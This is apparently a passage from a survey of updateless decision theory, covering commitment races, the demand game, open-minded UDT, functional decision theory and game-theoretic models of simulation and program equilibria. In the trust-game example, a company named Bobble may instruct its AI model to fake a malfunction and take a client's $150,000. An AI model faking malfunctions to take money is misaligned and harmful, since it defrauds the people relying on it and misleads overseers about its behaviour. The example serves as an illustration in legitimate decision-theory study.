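An updateless agent has an advantage over a player who updates. In Chicken, it can adopt a policy of driving on, and an opponent who learns of this policy and updates will swerve. Two updateless agents can't both have this advantage. Each has to choose a policy before looking at the other's, so Demski compared them to two people who write down their decisions at the same time and promise not to peek.

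Suppose two such agents play the demand game. They get $5 each if both adopt the policy of writing 5, but nothing if both write 9, expecting the other to yield. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players will reach "equilibrium selection". Players who update can draw on their experience of how others behave, but an updateless agent sets that experience aside when it chooses, so it knows little about which equilibrium it is in.

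Choosing early also makes the choice harder. An agent that picks a number has 11 options, while an agent that picks a reply to each of the 11 numbers it might foresee has 11^11, or about 285 billion. The second agent also has less time to choose, because it wants to settle on a policy early enough for its opponent to take it into account. It also wants the policy to be simple enough for the opponent to work out. If it relies on a logical inductor, the early probabilities may be poor, because the inductor's guarantees apply only in the long run.

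Agents could instead learn which equilibrium to expect through real or imagined practice. In "fictitious play", each player imagines many rounds, counts the other's moves, and responds to the pattern so far. Demski objected that players who learn this way are in effect playing a repeated game, which has many equilibria. Under the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if players care enough about later rounds and each gets more than the others could limit them to. In the demand game, a player can limit the other to nothing by always writing 10. A split of 9 to 1 in every round can therefore be an equilibrium if each player expects the other to respond to any departure from it by writing 10 forever.

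Demski thought that even agents who cooperate by proof are learning in this sense. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates. When its behaviour is computed step by step, FairBot cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects, a strategy known in repeated games as grim trigger. Demski concluded that agents need some kind of learning to coordinate, though they may need to learn only about logical facts and could remain updateless about what they observe.

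UDT coordinates copies of a single agent because the copies start from the same prior, which two different agents may not share. People usually have similar expectations because they have learned about the same world. An updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior instead of what it has since learned, so it gives up this source of agreement.

Slepnev went further in the discussion, saying that games with several players have no best player because the best strategy depends on who else exists. Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone, but still wanted a theory that treats other agents like any other uncertain part of the world.

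### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the problem its usual name, "commitment races", later in 2019. He considers players who choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the choice arose. Once someone has made a credible threat, such a player gives in because that has better consequences than resisting. It also makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Each player can therefore gain by committing before it learns what the other has committed to, which means committing before it has thought very much.

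If both players commit without knowing the other's commitment, they may crash. Kokotajlo pointed out that this can happen even if both only want to protect themselves. In his example, two agents each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different theories of bargaining to decide what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their maximum possible gain.

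Suppose players A and B are dividing $10, and B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5, because an equal split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of their maximum, which is $6.67 for A and $3.33 for B. If A commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B commits to the Nash solution, together they demand $11.67. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and punishes it.

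One reader suggested conditional commitments, which lapse if the agent meets an opponent who has already made an incompatible one. Kokotajlo answered that the agent still has to decide early which exceptions to allow. If it realises that some opponent will threaten it whatever it does, it may add an exception for that opponent and so give in. Another reader said that a commitment works only if the opponent learns about it, so a driver could wear a blindfold. But the opponent can still predict what the driver will do, and wearing the blindfold commits the driver to acting on whatever they already believed.

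The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. Two people live on a desert island. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, and makes the other work by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can escape by visibly becoming a "threat-ignorer", because a threat-fulfiller has nothing to gain by threatening someone who ignores threats. But in Parfit's story the threat-fulfiller forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat. Someone who accepts UDT would have to say that the refusal was rational too, if the policy of ignoring threats was rational.

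### What it costs to refuse

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when an opponent seems committed. He had developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two rational agents must defect against each other. He doubted just as much that whoever commits first gets $9, especially if that favours the player with less computing power. He thought a sane agent had no need to reward that player.

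Refusing leaves the agent worse off against opponents who won't change their number. Suppose that with probability q the human is unresponsive and always writes 9. Otherwise, the human is responsive, knows the agent's policy, and writes the number that does best against it. The agent foresees the human's number in both cases.

Always playing the best response earns the agent $1 from everyone, because responsive humans then write 9 as well. Always writing 5 earns $5 from responsive humans and nothing from the rest, so it averages 5(1 − q) dollars. That is more than $1 if q is below 4/5, which matches the earlier threshold of 0.2 for s.

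### Yielding some of the time

The agent can do better by sometimes yielding to a demand of 9. If it yields with probability y, demanding 9 earns the human $9y on average, while demanding 5 earns a certain $5. A responsive human therefore prefers to write 5 as long as y is below 5/9. The agent can set y just under that threshold, answering a 9 with 1 at that rate and with 5 the rest of the time, without encouraging anyone to demand 9.

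Responsive humans still give it $5, and unresponsive ones now give it nearly 5/9 of a dollar on average instead of nothing. The policy is worth about

5(1 − q) + (5/9)q = 5 − (40/9)q

dollars, which is more than $1 if q is below about 9/10.

| Share of unresponsive humans, q | Always best-respond | Always write 5 | Yield just under 5/9 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
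| 0.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $2.78 |
| 0.80 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.44 |
| 0.90 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 0.95 | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.78 |

The best value of y is either just under 5/9 or 1. Below 5/9, yielding more often gets the agent more from unresponsive humans without changing what responsive humans do. Above 5/9, responsive humans switch to 9, and the agent gets y dollars on average from everyone, so it does best by yielding every time. It should yield just under 5/9 of the time if it thinks fewer than nine in ten humans are unresponsive, and every time if it thinks more are.

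This rule comes from Yudkowsky, who stated it in his reply to Kokotajlo and in a work of fiction where children learn to divide 12 sweets. If one child proposes to keep 7 and give the other 5, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the proposer expects slightly less than the fair share of 6. In 2013, Yudkowsky had proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side does worse than in a fair one, but he did not use probabilities to ensure this.

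In the demand game, the rule for any demand n above 5 is to yield with a probability just under 5/n:

| Human writes | Agent yields just under | Human expects just under | Agent expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The rule isn't meant as retaliation. Suppose the human sincerely believes $6 is their fair share. The players still reach an agreement about five times in six, so they waste about $1.67 on average. An agent that refused every demand above $5 would waste the whole $10.

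The agent can yield even more often if a clash would hurt the other player badly. Suppose that in Chicken each driver gets −100 in a crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would expect 2. Against an opponent who is bound to drive on, a driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the opponent worse off than the coin toss would, with an expected 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85.

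Even with this rule, the agent has to choose updatelessly, because it must keep to the rule after reading a 9. It must also use an estimate of q made before it saw the 9, since most people who write 9 may be unresponsive even if most people aren't.

### Who decides what is fair

Soto objected that the opponent can make the same kind of move. Suppose the human adopts the policy of writing 7 if the agent always yields to a 7, and 10 if it doesn't. An agent that responds to this policy will always yield to a 7, because it then gets $3 instead of nothing. The human has a reason to accept 5 when responding to the agent's rule, and the agent has a reason to accept 3 when responding to the human's policy, so the outcome depends on which of them responds to the other. Dai's game of cheating and punishing had the same difficulty.

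Yudkowsky denied that intelligent agents would compete in this way. He thought they would play so that neither could gain by being more sophisticated than the other. Soto agreed that agents could do this but saw no reason to expect most would. The principle that nobody should gain from extra sophistication is an idea of fairness, and an agent that expects most others to give way has a reason to reject it.

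Another participant found room for disagreement even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the fair outcome seems obvious. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. But the first player could submit a program that insists on a lottery in which both cooperate 55% of the time, and the first player defects while the second cooperates the other 45%. The second player would then expect 1.1, which is still better than mutual defection, and the first would expect 2.45.

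Kokotajlo considered giving an agent a firm rule against being exploited. An opponent exploits the agent only if the opponent benefits, so threats can't exploit an agent that never gives in to them. But the agent can still suffer if an opponent carries out a threat at a loss. If the agent writes 5 and an unresponsive human writes 9, nobody has exploited the agent, but it gets nothing. The rule protects the agent's income only to the extent that opponents respond to it.

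Dai was less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He had thought about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and he couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He suggested that agents might just try to win these races by being as clever as they can, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have, not derive one from first principles.

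### An opponent the agent hadn't thought of

A prior can also leave out some opponents. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. A Normal predictor foresees her whole policy and plays the best response to it. A Crazy predictor drives on regardless of her policy. Alice gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash.

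Suppose first that Alice knows about both types and assigns the Crazy type a prior probability of p. If her policy is always to drive on, a Normal predictor swerves and a Crazy one crashes into her, so her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor drives on, both types drive on and she gets −1. Always driving on is the better policy if p is below 1/10.

| Prior probability that the predictor is Crazy | Always drives on | Swerves if the predictor drives on |
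|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.30 | −3 | −1 |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 |

Now suppose Alice has never thought of Crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of driving on and expects the predictor to swerve. When it drives on instead, she realises it might be Crazy. A "closed-minded" agent would ignore this and keep to its policy. An "open-minded" agent asks what probability it should have given to Crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that is best under that revised prior. If Alice is open-minded and decides p should have been 0.3, she swerves.

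Open-mindedness differs from ordinary updating. If Alice's policy is to drive on, a Normal predictor swerves, so a predictor that drives on must be Crazy. An agent that updated on seeing the predictor drive on would always swerve. An open-minded Alice who thinks her prior probability p of a Crazy predictor should have been 0.05 still drives on, and crashes, because under that prior driving on looked best before she saw the predictor's move.

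If the revised prior leads Alice to swerve, she gets −1 instead of −10 against a Crazy predictor. But a Normal predictor can foresee this and drive on, knowing that its move will make her think of the Crazy type. She then gets −1 instead of 0 against the Normal predictor. The gain of 9 against Crazy predictors outweighs the loss of 1 against Normal ones exactly when p is above 1/10.

Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to change its policy if the change would let an opponent exploit it in this way. In this game, that agent always drives on, even when it now thinks the policy was bad from the start. They show that in some problems an agent can't both follow its revised prior and avoid being exploited. They prefer the agent that follows its revised prior, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

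One reader objected that an agent gives up value if it can revoke its commitments. When Alice is sure that her opponent is rational, a firm commitment to drive on makes the opponent swerve, while a revocable one gives the opponent a reason to drive on first. If she isn't sure, she should include that doubt in her probabilities from the start. The reader added that she can't expect future evidence to raise her probability of a Crazy opponent on average, since her current probability should already include any increase she expects.

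The reply was that Alice had never conceived of Crazy predictors, rather than having given them a low probability, so she had no expectation about them that her later beliefs could contradict. She could reserve some probability for possibilities she has overlooked, but she would still need to decide what to do when she thinks of a specific one. Such opponents aren't necessarily irrational, since they may have committed to a principle of fairness that she has never heard of.

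The objection is right that Alice loses something by keeping her commitment revocable, which in the model is 1 for every Normal predictor she meets. But an irrevocable commitment loses her 9 for every Crazy predictor, so the first loss alone doesn't show that she should be closed-minded.

Kokotajlo thought that open-mindedness doesn't end the race to commit first. If threats can change what an agent is aware of, others will make threats for that purpose. A defender of the proposal answered that Alice would have swerved anyway if she had known about Crazy predictors from the start, so the threat only makes her aware of something she would have wanted to know. This answers the charge that she is acting against her own revised prior, but it doesn't stop other players from racing to influence what she thinks of next.

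A prior can also be wrong in other ways. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega repeatedly asks for payment over the same coin toss. With the amounts used earlier, an agent that keeps the original probability of one half expects each $100 payment to be worth $4,950, however often it has paid. After 100 requests, it has lost $10,000 over a coin it knows landed tails, and it will pay again. An agent that can revise its prior can at least ask whether it was right to trust the offer.

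### Bargaining power and best responses

In 2024, Soto argued that updatelessness faces a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. An agent that lets its action depend on what its opponent does can always play the best response, but this gives the opponent a way to control it. If it instead acts independently of the opponent, it keeps its bargaining power but may clash with someone who won't give way.

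Learning everything and then deciding which information to use doesn't help, because an opponent can influence that decision too unless the agent made it earlier, when it knew less. Agents with different priors will choose differently, so two updateless agents may make incompatible commitments even if each follows its prior perfectly.

Soto compared a very updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on favourable bets. If the gambler bets all their money at even odds on a 60% chance of winning, their expected gain is 20% per bet, but they have only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Agents that insist on the policy with the highest expected value might likewise do badly in the long run. Soto acknowledged that agents who update might also lose most of their resources, by giving in too often.

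He also did not expect intelligence alone to solve the problem. Getting better at Go helps a player beat humans, but not copies of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to both cooperate and cheat. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily, without falling into commitment races.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to fear information, because it reacts to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the difficulty is deciding what the earlier self should want. The earlier self has to choose which facts may change its action before it knows much, and it can choose wrongly. For example, an agent that has resolved to insist on 5 loses nothing by learning that the human has written 9, but the resolution itself may have been a mistake.

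Another reader proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but update on their own computations. Such agents would have no reason to avoid thinking, and commitment races would end. The reader accepted that they would do badly in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, but saw no reason to expect many problems of that kind. However, UDT1.1 already works this way, and it gets only $1 in the demand game, which is such a problem. To get more, the agent would need a separate way to commit, and would have to use it before computing the human's number.

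Another suggestion was to design agents that no opponent would regret thinking about. Such an agent first tries to agree on a joint policy that is good for both players. If that fails, it limits the opponent to slightly less than they would have got from an agreement the agent considers fair. In Chicken, the drivers might first try to agree on a coin toss to decide who swerves. If one refused, the other would drive straight often enough to leave the refuser worse off than the toss would have. This extends Yudkowsky's rule for single demands to whole policies. Soto replied that the opponent may have a different idea of fairness and apply the same rule in return.

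Slepnev thought people want something from decision theory that it can provide only for a single player. He preferred to accept that games with several players are a separate problem. Soto largely agreed that the obstacle comes from the games themselves, but pointed out that agents might still do well in practice if they have good information about their likely opponents.

Dai had expressed similar doubts about UDT in 2023, writing that he wasn't sure it was even on the right track and that its main result had been to show that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. The open problems he listed included commitment races between agents that reason about each other's computations, and the values of agents who care specifically about themselves. Such an agent cares equally about both future copies before Omega copies it, but afterwards each copy cares only about itself. In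 more recent comments, Dai has called for more philosophers to work on problems relevant to AI safety, partly by making those problems clear to people outside philosophy.

### What would follow from another policy

To compare policies, UDT also needs an account of what would have happened if the agent had followed a different one. Dai's mathematical intuition and Slepnev's proofs were both attempts to supply this. In 2021, Demski argued in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent should expect the same from an action whether it asks "what would happen if I did this?" or "what should I expect on learning that I do this?" If the two answers differ, someone can offer the agent bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent expects to win $5 from writing 5 when it asks one question, and nothing when it asks the other. A bookmaker could sell it a claim on those winnings for $5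 and buy the claim back for nothing.

The difficulty is Troll Bridge, a problem in which an agent that reasons this way decides not to cross a safe bridge. To avoid this, Demski suggests computing the two expectations separately. They would agree in any situation the agent really faces, but could differ in some hypothetical ones. This wouldn't help an agent that has already computed the human's 9, because under either calculation it expects a 9 whatever it writes.

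The choice between the two questions matters more when agents are similar but not identical. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed and Schwarz reviewed. In FDT's usual form, an agent imagines changing the output of its own algorithm, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

But real agents can only approximate the ideal theory, and two of them will probably approximate it differently. If they do, changing one agent's output doesn't change the other's. An agent that considers only the effects of changing its own output therefore treats the other's move as fixed and defects. An agent that uses conditional probabilities can still treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, and cooperates if the two are similar enough.

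One reader thought the argument took these logical models too seriously. On this view, an agent builds such a model to predict the results of its decisions, and can build it in whatever way predicts them best. The agent could then treat two similar approximations as one algorithm, but how similar they have to be remains an open question. The demand game makes this question harder, because the human doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If the human has only heard how UDT agents behave, an agent that counts only changes in its own algorithm may conclude that its choice has no effect on the human's number, and yield.

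*Operationalizing FDT*, online by March 2026, tries to define these logical effects more exactly. It tests the definition on Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only after predicting that they will pay once they reach town. The hitchhiker is now in town and could leave without paying. In the paper's graph, the hitchhiker's algorithm affects the driver's prediction, which affects whether the hitchhiker reaches town. When the hitchhiker compares paying with not paying, they set aside everything they know about what lies further along the graph, including that they are in town. They then see that not paying would have left them in the desert, so they pay.

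To draw such a graph, the agent has to know which logical facts depend on which others. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests working this out from the agent's probabilities, but an agent that already knows the facts assigns them probabilities of 0 or 1, and it can't learn from those how the facts depend on each other. It may have to go back to an earlier state when it was still uncertain, for example by using the early probabilities of a logical inductor. This brings back the problem of choosing how early to go. Under this proposal, the agent also needs a separate commitment in order to pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, because the digit doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm and so the agent doesn't set aside its knowledge of the digit.

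In the demand game, this method would let the agent disregard the human's 9 if the human's number depends on the agent's policy. The agent would then see that the human would have written 5 against an agent that insists on 5, and could insist on 5 even after the simulation. But the human could draw the graph the other way round, with the agent's number depending on theirs, and insist on 9. This kind of graph can't contain both arrows because it doesn't allow loops, and each player benefits from leaving out a different one.

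## 2023 to 2026: games in which simulating the opponent is a choice

An agent that follows UDT1.1 can't choose whether to simulate its opponent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) makes simulation a choice. In its simulation games, one player, the simulator, can either choose a move as usual or give up c of its payoff to learn the other player's move in advance. A simulator that learns the move then plays its best response. The simulated player knows about this option and the value of c, but doesn't learn whether the simulator used it.

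### A trust game

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. She could let a company called Bobble manage the money with an AI assistant. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

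| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bobble | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, it earns more by defecting. She therefore walks out in every equilibrium, and neither gains anything.

Now suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and find out what it will do. If Bobble defects with probability d, her options are worth:

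- Trusting: 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d
- Simulating: 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d
- Walking out: 0

In equilibrium, Alice can't simulate Bobble every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating it. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect.

Suppose Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts Bobble. Bobble expects $25,000 from cooperating and $150,000 × (1 − s) from defecting, and these are equal when s is 5/6. Alice is willing to do either when trusting and simulating are worth the same to her, which happens when d, the probability that Bobble defects, is 7/100. In this equilibrium, Alice expects $16,250 and Bobble expects $25,000. The equilibria in which Alice walks out still exist, because simulating isn't worth $7,000 if she expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time.

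A player who simulates only some of the time must expect simulating to save exactly what it costs. Bobble defects 7% of the time, and simulating saves Alice $100,000 when that happens, so it saves her $7,000 on average, which is its cost. Alice simulates with probability 5/6, which depends only on Bobble's payoffs, so when simulation gets cheaper, she doesn't simulate more often, but Bobble defects less often. For any cost c between 0 and 20 (in thousands of dollars), Bobble defects with probability c/100 and still gets 25, while Alice gets 25 − 1.25c. Both gain from her ability to predict Bobble, but she bears the whole cost.

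### When the option helps and when it hurts

The trust game is one of what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any of the game's equilibria if the simulated player could openly commit to a move. They prove that the option to simulate gives every such game a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the old ones, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The proof assumes that any two replies that are equally good for the simulator are also equally good for the simulated player.

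In zero-sum games, simulation never hurts the simulator and never helps the other player. In other games, it can hurt either player or both. In general, it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the game without simulation.

In the example where cheap simulation leaves both players worse off, one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password, which the proposer could try to guess. A correct guess gives the proposer 200 and the partner −10, but a proposer who guesses wrong goes to jail and loses 999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the proposer doesn't guess, and the partner is happy to join. If simulation is cheap, the partner declines, because they foresee that the proposer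 would simulate them to learn the password and steal the money.

In the password game, the simulator loses because the other player is afraid of being simulated, and the two miss a profitable deal. In the demand game, the human wants the agent to foresee the demand for $9. If the demand succeeds, the human gains the money that the agent gives up, and the total is still $10.

The commitment game, another example in the same paper, is much closer to the demand game. The simulator chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

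| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses left, which is better for them whatever the simulator does. The simulator then chooses down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. But if the column player expects to be simulated, they choose right. The simulator's best response is now up, which gives the column player 2 and the simulator 1. As in the demand game, the simulated player chooses a move because of how the simulator will respond, and the simulator ends up worse off.

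The option to simulate can hurt the simulator even if it is free and voluntary. If c is 0, the old equilibrium still exists, but it is fragile. If the column player might choose right by mistake, the simulator does better by looking than by choosing down without looking. The column player then has a reason to choose right on purpose. If the simulator is paid to look, it always looks, and the old equilibrium disappears.

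The simulator can also end up worse off when simulating subtracts an amount c from its payoff. If c is 0.1, then in one equilibrium the column player chooses right 95% of the time, and the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise chooses up. The simulator's expected payoff is 0.95, less than half of what it gets in the old equilibrium, which is still an equilibrium of this game.

### The demand game with optional simulation

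The same method works for the demand game. Suppose the agent can write a number without looking, or pay c dollars to see the human's number and write the best response. If both write 5 and the agent doesn't look, neither has a reason to change. By looking, the agent would only pay to learn what it already expects, and a human who wrote 9 would get nothing, because the agent wouldn't see the 9 and would still write 5. All the other splits that were equilibria before are still equilibria for the same reason, including 9 to 1 in the human's favour.

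In another equilibrium, the agent looks 5/9 of the time and otherwise writes 5, so the human expects $5 from writing either 5 or 9. The human writes 9 with probability c, which makes looking worth exactly its cost. If c is 10 cents, the human writes 9 one time in ten, and the agent expects $4.50. When the agent's accuracy was fixed, 5/9 was also the accuracy above which the human preferred to demand 9.

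If someone pays the agent to look, it always looks, so the human writes 9. The human also writes 9 against an agent that simulates automatically. If looking is free, the agent can still write 5 without looking, but it would do as well by looking if the human writes 5, and better if the human writes any other number below 10. A human who knows this has good reason to suspect that the agent will look.

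A positive cost of simulation therefore partly answers Dai's objection that a weaker player can't check whether a stronger one has held back. If the human knows the agent expects a 5 and would lower its own payoff by simulating to confirm it, the human can believe the agent won't simulate. But the cost doesn't cause the players to expect a 5. If they expect a split of 9 to 1 instead, the agent writes 1 without simulating anyone.

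### Hidden randomness

The simulator in these games learns the other player's actual move, even if that player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns only the probability of each move. In rock-paper-scissors, this simulator gains nothing against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, while one that learns the actual move wins every time.

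This weaker form of simulation doesn't help in a simple trust game where Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot decides what happens to the money. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate.

Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but one that defects 1% of the time would earn him more, and Alice would still trust it. He can keep lowering the probability of cooperation until it reaches 5/6, where Alice breaks even on the loan. That break-even point leaves out the $2,000 she spent on simulating, because the money is already gone when she decides whether to trust the robot. She can foresee that simulating will never earn back its cost, so she doesn't simulate, and she walks out as she would have if simulating weren't an option.

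More generally, learning only probabilities adds no equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding. This result assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response when another response would be better for both players.

Simulation helps again if Alice can also trust Bob partially and the robot can't tell whether her trust is full or partial. Under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Bob takes $25,000 from Alice if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust. Bob earns less when she chooses it, so he has a reason not to let the robot's cooperation rate fall below that level.

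In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and otherwise submits one that always defects. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts Bob partially. She expects about $3,400 and he expects about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

Hidden randomness also protects secrets. In the password game, the partner could let a machine choose a random password, and the proposer would learn only that it was random. Some games therefore gain an equilibrium that is better for both players only if the simulator can't see the other player's random choices. In the demand game, hidden randomness makes no difference because the human has no secret to protect.

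### Programs that read each other

In the games described so far, only one player could examine the other. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and returns a move. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, no player can gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest example for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and anyone who switches to another program meets defection. But a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, discusses a more robust program, the ε-grounded FairBot. With ε set to 5%, it works as follows:

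1. With probability 5%, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

When two of these programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At every level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, each program above it copies that move, and both players get 2.

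If one player switches to a program that defects with probability d, FairBot defects with probability 0.95d. With the payoffs used earlier, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 when the other defects. The switching player's expected payoff is therefore 2 + d − 1.9d = 2 − 0.9d, which is less than 2 for any d above zero.

This equilibrium requires each program to respond to the other. If the second player's program couldn't read code and always cooperated, the first player could replace FairBot with a program that always defects and get a payoff of 3. A player who can predict an opponent has no reason to cooperate if the opponent can't predict them.

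Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general result about players who can hide their moves from the opponent. Such a player can replace any program they might submit with one that makes any move they like but looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, program equilibria without randomness give exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game without randomness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such player is enough to prevent cooperation, because that player can switch to defection unseen, and the other then does better to defect too.

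Programs that search for proofs can also cooperate, by Löb's theorem, and Oesterheld shows that FairBot cooperates with some of them. But two programs with equal ability to predict each other can still do very differently. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent defects. What they do against each other had been an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues settled it for a particular proof system:

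1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program gives the other. The same exchange turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs make opposite moves.
2. DupocBot cooperates only if it has proved that CupodBot cooperates. Everything the system proves is true, so DupocBot can't cooperate while CupodBot defects.
3. The only remaining possibility is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

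DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, however large k is. Neither finds the proof it searches for. DupocBot wins because it defects when it finds no proof, not because it predicts better or worse than CupodBot.

### When both players watch the same simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let two AI agents watch a simulation of their encounter together before they act, whereas in FairBot-style programs each player simulates the other separately. A single simulation doesn't help the agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After watching it, they know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect.

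The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, the agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the simulator refuses each request with a probability of, say, 1%. Agents can't tell whether they are real or simulated, so an agent about to act should give itself only a 1% chance of being real.

Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection, and defect after that. An agent that defects first gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and both defect, so its real counterpart gets 1. The expected payoff of defecting first is therefore 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating.

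The game is equivalent to a repeated game in which another round follows with probability 99%, so it also has unfair equilibria. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. In the demand game, the agents could likewise settle on 5 and 5, or on 9 and 1. Giving both players the same ability to predict therefore doesn't guarantee a fair outcome.

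With three or more players, separate simulations can also fail, because if a program simulates two opponents, each of which simulates two more, the number of simulations may grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop simulating at the same depth. The programs can then reach any outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could hold that player to.

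Without shared randomness, the players' programs sometimes can't coordinate a punishment. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 14. To stop a defector, the other two pirates must both hire a lawyer. If their programs detect defection independently, sometimes only one hires a lawyer. A pirate who defects three-quarters of the time can then expect more than 10 gold pieces, however the others respond.

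### What an equilibrium doesn't tell the agent

All of these models describe which combinations of strategies are stable, rather than what a single updateless agent should do. The simulation games also assume that a simulator always plays its best response to what it sees. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits their results. It rules out an agent that sees a 9 and writes 5 anyway, which is the behaviour that UDT's defenders want to justify.

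They also contrast their games with Newcomb's problem. In a simulation game, the predictor has its own interests, as in the demand game, and it also decides whether to predict.

In a program game, a player can submit a program that refuses a demand for 9. However, as *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* notes, the rational players are usually taken to be the people who submit the programs, not the programs themselves. A person can choose a program before it reads anything, but an updateless agent is itself a program, so it would have to make that choice while it runs, before it has computed too much.

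Even a person choosing in advance has to decide which equilibrium to aim for. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others could limit them to. In the demand game, two programs that write 2 when they recognise each other and 10 otherwise are therefore in equilibrium, although they leave $6 unclaimed. The definition gives no reason to prefer 5 and 5 to this outcome, or to 9 and 1.

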